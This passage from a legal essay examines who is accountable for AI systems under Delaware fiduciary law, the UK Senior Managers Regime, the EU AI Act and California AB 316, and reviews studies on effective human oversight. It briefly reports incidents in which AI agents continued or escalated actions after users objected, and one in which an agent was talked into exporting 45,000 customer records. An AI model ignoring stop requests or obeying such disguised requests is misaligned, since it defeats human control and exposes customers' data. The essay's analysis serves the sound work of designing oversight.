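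Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that AI undermines the reason for this leniency. Courts defer to directors because directors largely make their decisions themselves and are better placed than judges to do so. If a board adopts the output of a system that it neither understands nor questions, a court may have no human judgment to defer to. They conclude that deference is defensible only where AI tools "mediate, rather than substitute for, human judgment".

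They do not expect directors to read code. Directors should have enough understanding, or access to enough advice, to ask about a system's data and limits and whether it serves the company's aims. They divide failures into three types:

- *Procedural neglect* is a lack of the necessary documents and controls, such as a risk management process or proper logs.
- *Epistemic abdication* occurs when the controls exist but directors accept the vendor's assurances without questioning them.
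- *Structural complicity* is deliberate tolerance of a known risk, for example by declining an outside audit because it might reveal a liability.

Delaware law already covers the worst cases of neglect and complicity, which resemble the two breaches described in *Stone*. Abdication does not fit either breach as easily. Montagnani and Passador compare it to a Delaware case about the sale of Del Monte Foods, in which the court criticised directors for relying on financial advisers with a conflict of interest without questioning them properly. They think courts are increasingly likely to expect similar diligence about AI systems, especially if the vendor's commercial interests differ from the company's. Their prediction is based on cases about human advisers, and they overstate one precedent when they write that the court in *Marchand* found a breach.

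Even if much of this is right, existing law may be adequate. Under Allen's test, courts already consider whether directors made a good faith effort to inform themselves and exercise judgment. If a board bought a rival for $300 million on a model's recommendation, and no director asked how the model had valued the company, a court could find, without any new theory about AI, that the directors had made no such effort. Montagnani and Passador themselves propose no new duties and want directors to treat AI like any other input to a decision.

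The main disagreement is over a director who tries to understand the system and fails. Suppose Pryce asks the vendor how the model reached its valuation, sincerely tries to follow the answer, doesn't understand it and votes for the purchase anyway. Allen would probably protect her. He quotes an earlier judge's view that directors are general advisers rather than specialists, and that shareholders who elect a director cannot complain that she lacks abilities she never claimed to have. Montagnani and Passador hold that a director who cannot question the system has not exercised the judgment that deserves deference. Their rule may be better for a decision worth $300 million, but it is stricter than the standard Delaware courts have applied.

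Their distinction is also less useful below board level. The pharmacy chain's system may replace a pharmacist's judgment entirely, but the directors never checked prescriptions themselves. They decided to adopt the system, and they could have made that decision carefully. After that, they need information about how the system performs, which brings the question back to *Caremark*.

Existing law has a gap that better reports would not close. A breach of the duty of oversight requires bad faith, which is a state of mind. If the board sets up sensible reporting, the officers read everything and the system still causes a disaster that nobody foresaw, no one has breached that duty. The company may have to compensate the patients, and its shareholders would bear the cost.

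### What must reach whom

Applied to an AI system, these decisions make the information condition fairly specific:

- *Reports.* If a central legal or safety risk of the company depends on the system, managers must report on that risk regularly, whether or not they think anything is wrong.
- *Recipients.* The reports must go to the officer responsible for the area and, at least in summary, to the board or one of its committees.
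- *Ignored warnings.* Someone ignores a warning if she knows of information that is material to her duties and consciously fails to investigate it, act on it or pass it on.

A program could check most of the first two requirements. It could confirm that a patient safety report exists for each quarter, that the chief pharmacist and the directors received it, and that the minutes record a discussion. It could also find every warning with no recorded response after, say, 30 days. It could not determine whether a director consciously left a warning unanswered, and the delivery records could be misleading. If the system sends each director 200 alerts a day, the records will show that every director received the important one, even if none of them noticed it.

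The people running the program would also need to know where the figures came from. The pharmacy system cannot count the dangerous combinations it fails to recognise. If the quarterly report drew only on the system's log, the board would have seen no change in March, because the 40 missed cases were in the pharmacists' notes.

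## Laws that require a named person: the UK Senior Managers Regime and the EU AI Act

At the pharmacy chain, the chief technology officer and the chief pharmacist could each leave the missed drug combinations to the other. A UK law and an EU law are meant to prevent this by making organisations assign people in advance. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires financial firms to record which senior manager runs which part of the business, and regulators can fine that manager personally. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use certain AI systems to assign people to oversee them.

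Suppose Pryce takes a job in London as chief operations officer of a large investment firm, which runs a rebalancing system like hers for 4,000 clients. The firm is the clients' agent and owes them loyalty. The regulators have Pryce on file as the manager for the firm's technology.

### A name on file

In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that senior bankers had dodged accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most UK financial firms. Two regulators enforce it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

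When a firm asks a regulator to approve a senior manager, it submits a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business she will manage. The firm must revise the statement if her responsibilities change significantly. A program could compare these statements with a list of the firm's AI systems and report every system that falls under no manager or under several.

Senior managers' responsibilities for AI are likely to overlap. DLA Piper's *Financial Services in Focus* explains that, in larger firms, the FCA places technology systems, including AI, within both the chief operations function and the risk function. Each senior manager is also responsible for the use of AI in her own area. A fault in the rebalancing system could therefore be the responsibility of Pryce, the chief risk officer and the head of investment management, and the regulator could act against all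 three.

To avoid such overlaps, the FCA consulted on whether to create a specific responsibility for AI that firms would have to give to a senior manager, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. The alternatives were to add AI to existing statements or to issue guidance on what managers should do. By October 2026, the FCA had decided against proposing new rules. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own business areas, starting at the design stage.

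The person in charge may also be a temporary replacement. Since April 2026, under the FCA's *PS26/6*, a firm has had 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, who can act in the role until the regulator decides. The conduct rules for senior managers apply to the replacement in the meantime. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes a bill that would repeal the detailed statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities and leave much of the regime to the regulators' own rules.

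### Reasonable steps

Under section 66A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the FCA can act against a senior manager who broke one of its conduct rules or was knowingly involved in her firm's breach of a requirement. It can also act against a manager who did not know about the breach, if three things are true:

- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The senior manager was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
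- She did not take the steps to avoid it that one could reasonably expect of a person in her position.

Suppose an update causes the system to sell £20 million of clients' bonds at 3% below the market price, which costs them £600,000 and breaks the rules on how firms execute trades. Pryce's statement covers trading technology, so the dispute would be about the third element, whether Pryce took reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The FCA might ask whether anyone tested the update on past data, whether the system had a minimum sale price and whether someone on duty could stop it.

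Parliament has changed who has to prove the third element. The test in Part 4 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 required the manager to satisfy the PRA that she had taken reasonable steps. Part 2 of the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 made the absence of reasonable steps an element of the misconduct, so the regulator now has to prove it.

This matters for a computable definition because a program needs a rule for missing records. If nobody can find evidence that the firm tested the update, a program that followed the 2013 version would return "misconduct", while one that followed the 2016 version would return "not established". A human judge could also infer from the missing record that nobody ran a test.

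The UK test is much easier to fail than Delaware's bad faith test. A senior manager who accepted a report like the pharmacy chain's, with the March errors hidden in an annual average, could face a fine if a reasonable manager would have asked for monthly figures.

Under one of the conduct rules, a senior manager who delegates her responsibilities must choose an "appropriate person" and oversee that person's work effectively. The word "person" raises the same difficulty as the trustee's "agent", since software is not a person. The most natural reading is that Pryce delegates to the staff who use the software and must oversee how they use it.

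### The fine on Carlos Abarca

The 2023 fine on Carlos Abarca shows how a regulator treats a named manager who relied on a supplier, although the case did not involve AI. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a UK bank. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform run by SABIS, a company in the same corporate group. According to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*, the resulting failures affected 5.2 million customers, some of whom waited more than six months for normal service to return. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, and in December 2022 the two regulators fined it £48.65 million.

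Abarca was responsible for TSB's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules and for its key outsourcing relationship, according to a Bank of England news release. The PRA set his penalty at £116,600 and reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he agreed to settle, according to its *Final Notice* (2023). It penalised him for breaking a conduct rule, so it did not need the three-part test for managers. But the conduct rule also requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *IT migration and outsourcing lessons from the latest SMCR enforcement case* (2023) explains.

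The PRA criticised the preparation for the move. The Stack, a technology publication, quotes its finding that eight weeks beforehand TSB "had still not ensured" that SABIS's model for managing its own suppliers was fully developed. SABIS had acknowledged a gap in its controls, and the two companies did not fully close it in time. City A.M.'s *TSB Bank's ex-chief information officer fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle* reports that Abarca failed to ensure that TSB itself had obtained sufficient assurance from the supplier before going ahead. The PRA dated his misconduct from March 2016 to 22 April 2018, the weekend of the move, so he was fined for two years of poor supervision, and the penalty did not depend on how he handled the crisis afterwards.

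Pryce would face a similar problem if a vendor told her that an update had "passed all internal tests". She would need to see results for portfolios like her clients' and to know whether the vendor had built its product on another company's model. If the answers were incomplete, she would have to delay the update. Delaying the update would be harder for her than for Abarca, because TSB's move had one launch date on which somebody could refuse to proceed, while an AI vendor may change its model every month without asking.

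The case has limited value as a precedent because Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what a reasonable chief information officer would have done.

### What the FCA expects of managers who use AI

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* criticised the regulators and the Treasury for doing too little about the risks of AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including an explanation of the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

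According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), some in the industry objected that it was unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand, and the FCA replied that it is reasonable to expect a degree of understanding. The FCA can fairly ask a manager why she deployed a system she could not oversee, because she can usually decline to deploy it. The objection would be a good one if managers had to explain every output.

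The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed on 19 October. It contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Senior managers do not have to be technical experts, but they must understand enough to oversee their own areas and challenge decisions made there.

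David Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* that the findings do little to clarify what the FCA expects. His complaint is fair because the committee asked how much assurance is enough, and "sufficient understanding" mostly restates the question. The FCA argues that firms and their uses of AI differ too much for a single standard. It may also be wary of a fixed checklist, because it warns elsewhere against treating human oversight as box-ticking.

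The examples of poor practice are more informative than the general standard because they describe conduct that a manager would struggle to defend. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who would handle problems, and that adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Others accepted vendors' assurances without challenging or testing them. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) cites the FCA's warning that human review of AI outputs can give false comfort while problems with the model remain.

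Reliance on vendors is common. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October, with detailed findings from 105 firms. For third-party AI systems that the firms considered highly material, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. That figure does not show how many also ran their own tests, so it does not establish that all of them are repeating TSB's mistake.

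In the same survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, so Pryce's system is unusual. The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* lists the five levels. At the fourth, "approver", the AI prepares an action and a human signs off on the key steps. At the fifth, "observer", the AI acts under prior approval while a human monitors. Pryce's system is at the fifth level. She has no opportunity to approve a trade, so her reasonable steps must consist of limits and tests beforehand and monitoring afterwards.

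The FCA plans to develop a "trusted framework" for such systems with the industry and AI developers. It is supposed to cover delegated authority and accountability, but the FCA has given little detail. Nikhil Rathi, its chief executive, told the Treasury Committee on 13 October that his priority was to make full use of the FCA's existing powers.

### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems across all industries, and its strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that assesses whether people are creditworthy, screens job applicants or prices life and health insurance. Portfolio rebalancing is not classed as high-risk, so these rules probably wouldn't apply to Pryce's system even if her firm ran it for clients in Paris.

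Article 26(2) requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers are organisations or individuals that use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. Article 14(4) requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to supply it in a form that gives these overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

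Suppose a bank in Lyon uses AI to decide on loans and assigns a loan officer to oversee it.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What the loan officer might do |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice that refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled in a week |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Recheck a sample of cases without looking at the system's score first |
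| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 620 means an estimated 8% chance of default |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve an applicant whom the system refused |
| Intervene, or halt the system safely | Stop all automated decisions until the developer finds the fault |

Understanding, awareness and interpretation fall under the information condition for an accountable principal, and the powers to override and halt fall under the authority condition. Article 26(2) again requires the overseer to have authority. In some respects the list is more exact than anything in trust or company law. Part of it is also easy to check, since a program could confirm that the bank has assigned someone to each system, that her training is up to date and that her account can operate the stop control.

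However, the Act does not make the loan officer accountable for the loans. Article 26(2) requires the bank to assign her as overseer but places no obligation on her. If the bank assigns somebody without training, a national authority can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act has no equivalent of the UK's approval process or statement of responsibilities, and the overseer does not have to be senior. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14(5) generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but the Act does not make them liable for a mistake.

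There is a good argument for this choice. The loan officer did not buy the system, set its approval threshold or decide how many cases she would review in an hour. If she had to answer for a biased model, the bank could blame her to protect the managers who chose it. The organisation also has the money to compensate people. The drawback is that a bank with 60 overseers may have nobody who must personally explain why it adopted the system. The UK regime deals with that problem by holding senior managers accountable, since they are more likely to have the authority to refuse a system.

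A firm could combine the two approaches by having trained overseers for individual decisions and one senior manager who answers for whether their oversight is adequate. The AI Act allows this because Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own oversight and does not affect their duties under other laws. The Act also treats banks and other financial institutions as meeting the deployer's duty to monitor the system if they comply with EU rules on internal governance.

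None of these obligations on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until then there will be no enforcement decisions to show how much training or authority is "necessary".

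### California removes one defence

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill does not designate a person to be accountable for the system.

This rules out arguments like Air Canada's about its chatbot. Courts would probably reject such arguments anyway while they treat programs as instruments, but the statute will still apply if they begin to treat capable AI systems as something more. In a joint statement on 30 October 2026, summarised by Legal 500, the FCA and three other UK regulators similarly said that an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

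AB 316 leaves most other defences available, so a defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and the fault of others. Suppose a patient in California sues the pharmacy chain after taking a dangerous combination of drugs. The chain could not argue that the system "decided by itself" to let the prescription through, but it could argue that the vendor had changed the model overnight without notice and that no reasonable pharmacy would have expected the change. A jury might then put 60% of the fault on the vendor.

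The permitted argument about foreseeability can resemble the forbidden one about autonomy, because "nobody could have predicted what the system would do" is evidence for the first and also roughly what people mean when they call a system autonomous. Courts will have to separate the two. It would be more sensible to ask whether the defendant should have foreseen the general kind of failure, since the exact output of a complex model is nearly always unpredictable. For example, a pharmacy can foresee that screening software will miss some dangerous combinations even if it cannot predict which ones.

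The statute also does not create a duty or make anyone liable without fault, so the plaintiff must still prove an ordinary legal claim. If Pryce's trust were in California, AB 316 would stop her from blaming her software for an imprudent sale. It would not settle whether the court should judge the sale itself or her decision to rely on the system.

### Answering to a regulator and answering to a beneficiary

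Pryce's duties as a senior manager differ from her duties as a trustee, even if she runs similar software in both jobs. Under the conduct rules, she answers to the regulators, who decide whether to investigate her and can fine or ban her. The 4,000 clients can complain, but they cannot make the FCA bring a case and do not receive any fine. TSB's customers got their redress from the bank, not from Abarca's penalty.

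A trustee owes her duty to the beneficiaries, and the usual remedy for a breach is to restore what the trust lost. But if Pryce took a £10,000 commission for sending the trust's trades to a particular broker, she would normally have to hand it over even if the trust had lost nothing. An adult beneficiary who understood the arrangement could consent to it in advance. The firm's clients cannot similarly excuse a senior manager from the conduct rules, because those rules also protect the public.

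The FCA's Consumer Duty comes closer to loyalty, because it requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. But the duty falls on the firm, and under the FCA's guidance it does not turn a firm into a fiduciary if it was not one already. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person seriously affected by a high-risk system's output can often demand an explanation from the deployer. A refused loan applicant in Lyon could therefore demand one from the bank, even though the bank is not her fiduciary.

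In US pension law, ERISA's named fiduciary is a designated person who owes duties to the members of the plan, but a person designated under the UK regime does not necessarily owe such duties to the firm's clients. After the £600,000 loss on the bonds, the FCA might find that Pryce had taken reasonable steps and close its case against her. The clients could still claim the money from the firm, which owed them loyalty and care. Pryce's statement of responsibilities might help them show who controlled the system, but it would not make her their fiduciary.

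## Four conditions for an effective human overseer

The bank in Lyon can satisfy the EU AI Act's staffing rule by giving its loan officer training, authority and support, but she might still be unable to stop a bad decision. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to define when a human overseer is effective. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and then work out what a person needs in order to do that. In their view, an overseer is effective if and only if she has all of the following:

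- *Causal power.* She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access.* She knows enough about her situation, including which risk is imminent and what would reduce it.
- *Self-control.* She can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions.* She intends to do what her role requires, which means reducing risks while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

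Suppose the bank's system starts refusing every applicant over 60. The loan officer lacks only causal power if she sees the fault and presses a stop button that isn't connected. She lacks only epistemic access if the button works but her screen doesn't show applicants' ages. She lacks only self-control if she understands the fault and wants to stop it but freezes in panic. She lacks only fitting intentions if she could easily stop the refusals but lets them continue because she dislikes lending to older people.

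Sterz and colleagues' own example of missing self-control is someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. The case is less clear because a person whose mind has wandered also stops knowing what the vehicles are doing. They accept that the conditions overlap in this way.

The four conditions have no fixed thresholds, by design. A factory robot may need a stop button, while a university admissions tool may only need an overseer who can disregard its recommendations. This makes the definition widely applicable, but two people could disagree about whether the same loan officer qualifies as an effective overseer.

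The first three conditions come from philosophical accounts of moral responsibility. According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to a risk is morally responsible for reducing it. They summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". Several people can be responsible at once, so the bank's managers would share responsibility for the refusals if they also met the three conditions. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their account as a legal definition.

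### Why accountability needs a duty instead of an intention

Suppose Pryce, as trustee, lets her system send the children's trades to an expensive broker because the broker pays her a commission. She knows what the system is doing and could stop it at any time. Her intentions make her an ineffective overseer, but she is still accountable to the children. If accountability required fitting intentions, a trustee could escape it by being dishonest.

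An overseer can also be effective without being accountable as a fiduciary. A family friend who watches the trades as a favour and has a login that lets him pause them might meet all four conditions, but he would not ordinarily owe the children a trustee's duties.

Epistemic access covers only what the overseer knows, while the information condition also covers what she should have known. If Pryce never opens the system's reports, she lacks epistemic access to a fault they describe. Read literally, the definition implies that she is not morally responsible for failing to correct the fault.

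Sterz and colleagues could reply that Pryce met their conditions earlier, when she decided not to open the reports, and is responsible for that decision. They could say the same of a trustee who was too drunk to stop a sale but had been sober when she left the system running. This is a good reply, but it makes responsibility depend on earlier decisions, and the definition does not specify which ones count.

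### Authority without causal power

A person can have formal authority over a system without the causal power to stop it, or the reverse. Pryce may have the right to stop her system but find that it keeps trading when she tries. An engineer with the right password may be able to halt a system she has no authority to touch.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents involving AI agents, contains many cases of this kind. In 25 of the 42 failures of intervention involving less autonomous agents, the agent received the user's objection but continued or even escalated its mistaken actions. This was the most common pattern in that group.

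In other incidents, nobody had a chance to object. In one, someone got a financial firm's reconciliation agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. The agent did not need anyone's approval, and the firm's log recorded the export only after the data had left. Because these incidents are all failures, they cannot show how often agents ignore their users, but they do show that telling an agent to stop is less reliable than cutting off its access.

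An overseer may also have a working control but good reasons not to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that overriding a system should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". If the Lyon bank judges its loan officer by how many files she closes, and each override requires a 20-minute report, she will probably override less often than she should. She would still have causal power, because Sterz and colleagues distinguish unattractive options from useless ones. But they suggest that having to file a report could discourage an overseer from correcting the system, which would make her intentions unfit for the role. The bank's managers should have to answer for that burden, since they created it.

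### A drone that nobody could save

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how restricting an overseer's choices affects her sense of responsibility. They asked 280 people, recruited online, to oversee a simulated delivery drone, and kept data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos. Near the end of each, an alarm announced a problem such as strong wind or a broken camera. Ten seconds later, the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action, such as landing or flying higher.

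The screen always showed six actions. One group could select all six, while a simulated AI greyed out all but four, two or one for the other groups. In the first nine rounds, the action that would save the drone was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

People with only one option felt significantly less responsible than people in each of the other groups. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

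Faas and colleagues report H, a statistic from the Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares how groups rank on a measure. They do not report effect sizes, but a standard formula converts H into eta squared (η²), roughly the share of the variation in ranks that is associated with the group a person was in:

η² = (H − k + 1) / (n − k)

Here k is the number of groups (4) and n is the number of participants (274). For felt responsibility, H was 98.87, which gives (98.87 − 3) / 270, or about 0.36. Researchers conventionally call anything above 0.14 large. The effect was about 0.21 for whether people thought they had caused the crash or could have prevented it, and about 0.06 for whether they thought they understood or could have foreseen it. Ratings of the AI's responsibility differed only slightly between groups (0.03), and ratings of the developer's did not differ significantly. People with one option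 therefore felt less responsible without assigning much more responsibility to the AI or the developer.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But in the tenth round every action led to a crash, so nobody had a meaningful choice. Participants with several options still felt responsible for the crash, so their feelings seem to have depended on the choices they appeared to have. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, they were not morally responsible for failing to save the drone, because they lacked the causal power to save it.

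This makes feeling responsible limited evidence of accountability. A company could make its overseers feel responsible by giving them two buttons that do nothing useful. The statement participants rated is also ambiguous, since "I was responsible" can mean that I caused the crash, that I deserve blame or that preventing it was my job. After a careless sale, Pryce owes the children the same duty whether she feels terrible or feels nothing.

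A lack of felt responsibility can still be a useful warning. If overseers report that nothing depends on them, their employer should check whether they have any real choices. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that participants with one option found the work less meaningful than those with two or six. Among people with several options, those who felt more autonomous also made more accurate decisions, but this correlation does not show that feeling autonomous made them more accurate. The participants were not drone experts and nothing real was at stake, so the effects could differ in an actual job.

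### Whether overseers catch errors

In the first nine rounds, the simulated AI never removed the correct action, so the drone experiment could not test whether people notice bad advice. Experiments that do test this have mostly discouraging results.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did and how confident they were. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would expose the fault, or misread the evidence they had. An overseer's signed statement that she reviewed the work and was satisfied is therefore weak evidence that the work was sound.

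An experiment with radiologists gives a clearer idea of how large the problem can be. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

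| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. According to the review, the figures should not be applied directly to practice, since the experimenters had invented the AI product. A hospital would probably also reject a system that was wrong 30% of the time. But a more reliable system would not necessarily be easier to oversee, because people tend to pay less attention to a system that is usually right.

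People can also adopt the biases of the system they are supposed to correct. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people working without AI selected job candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When they received recommendations from a racially biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

Better displays do not necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. The paper presents an interface that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The interface helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

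These results may not apply to every workplace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks, so they may be a poor guide to how a professional performs when she knows her clients and can ask a colleague. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which operators did catch automated errors. Organisations should therefore test their own overseers, since a training certificate does not show how many errors a person catches. The Lyon bank could insert 50 files with known errors into the loan officer's normal work and count how many she finds. If she finds 12, her review catches about a quarter of such errors.

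### 2.9 seconds per decision

*The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, describes a "supervision paradox" in which one adviser nominally supervises 10,000 AI-managed accounts. If each account produces one decision in an eight-hour day, she has about 2.9 seconds for each decision, assuming she takes no breaks.

In the drone experiment, people watched a problem develop for ten seconds before they could respond. Those with only one option then took about 4.0 seconds to click it in the first round and about 2.9 seconds by the fifth. The adviser would therefore have about as long to make each decision as those people took to click a single button.

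Two other studies give a rough idea of how long real checking takes. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to a language model spent an average of 519 seconds on each written case.

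| Task | Seconds per item | Items in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising 10,000 accounts | 2.9 | 10,000 |
| Checking AI-graded student answers | 14.6 | 1,968 |
| Working through medical cases with a language model | 519 | 55 |

A routine rebalancing trade needs less thought than a diagnosis. But even at the graders' pace, one person would need five working days to check one day's decisions.

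ZwillGen concludes that the adviser's ability to judge any specific decision is "effectively zero", and that her fiduciary duty therefore "retreats". The arithmetic supports the conclusion about her judgment, but it does not follow that her duty retreats. Whoever decided that one adviser should supervise 10,000 accounts had much longer than 2.9 seconds to consider it, and the firm still owes its clients loyalty and care when it makes such choices. ZwillGen accepts that the law can hold the firm liable, but worries that clients will lose a professional who is obliged to put them first when she exercises discretion. That would be a real loss for a client who is paying for personal judgment.

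The adviser could also review a sample. If she examined 100 decisions a day, she would have almost five minutes for each. Suppose she recognises every bad decision she examines:

- If 300 of the day's 10,000 decisions are bad, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.
- If only 10 are bad, the chance falls to about 10%. On average, the system would make about 100 bad decisions before she found one.

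Sampling can therefore give her enough information about common faults, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. If a rare fault could ruin a client, the firm needs limits that block the trade before it happens. The firm could also use software to choose which decisions she reviews, but she would then depend on that software to recognise the fault.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that neither reviewing outputs nor testing agents before deployment catches errors reliably, so people must supervise agents while they run. Even if that is right, one adviser can't supervise 10,000 accounts this way. The firm would have to hire more people, slow the system down or let it make fewer kinds of decisions.

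### The moral crumple zone

If one of the 10,000 accounts suffers a large loss, the adviser is easy to blame because her name is on the account. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

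One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing into the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the plant's managers had ignored persistent problems with clogged filters. Newspapers nevertheless blamed the accident mainly on human error.

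Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the automated system returned control to the pilots. One pilot raised the plane's nose when he needed to lower it. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where they mainly monitored automation. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

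Aviation also shows the gap between authority and causal power. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" an aircraft and the "final authority" over its operation. Yet in an Airbus's normal mode, the computers override any pilot command that would take the plane outside safe flying conditions. Elish objects that people and machines now share control while responsibility still rests with the pilot. She does not object to the automation itself, which has made flying much safer.

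She is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she does not claim that operators are always innocent. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver may have been streaming video. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking, were disabled while the software was driving. If the driver was streaming video, she deserves some blame, but so does the company that relied on her to watch a car that mostly drove itself.

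Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Reporters blamed the machine. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that investigators had spent months on the case before it became public.

Operators may blame themselves, as some participants did after the drone crash that nobody could have prevented. Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

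The authority condition gives the adviser some protection, because she did not choose the number of accounts and cannot slow the system down. If the manager who approved the arrangement owed the clients a duty, that manager is a better candidate for the accountable principal. Otherwise, the firm is. Pryce, as sole trustee, has no such excuse because she set up the arrangement herself. The adviser would still have to answer for her own conduct if, for example, she signed a report stating that she had reviewed all 10,000 decisions.

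## Turning loyalty and care into requirements a system can be tested against

A program can check a trade against Pryce's $200,000 limit because the limit is a number, but it cannot check one against the instruction to act loyally and carefully. Even rules that look exact can be interpreted differently. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, recounts an experiment in which 52 programmers each automated the enforcement of simple speed limits. When run on the same driving data, the programs differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued.

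Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, propose a procedure for writing such requirements. It applies to what they call a Fiduciary AI, a system that upholds the fiduciary duties its operator owes to other people. The designer or auditor works through six steps:

1. Understand the context in which the system operates.
2. Identify the beneficiaries (whom they call principals).
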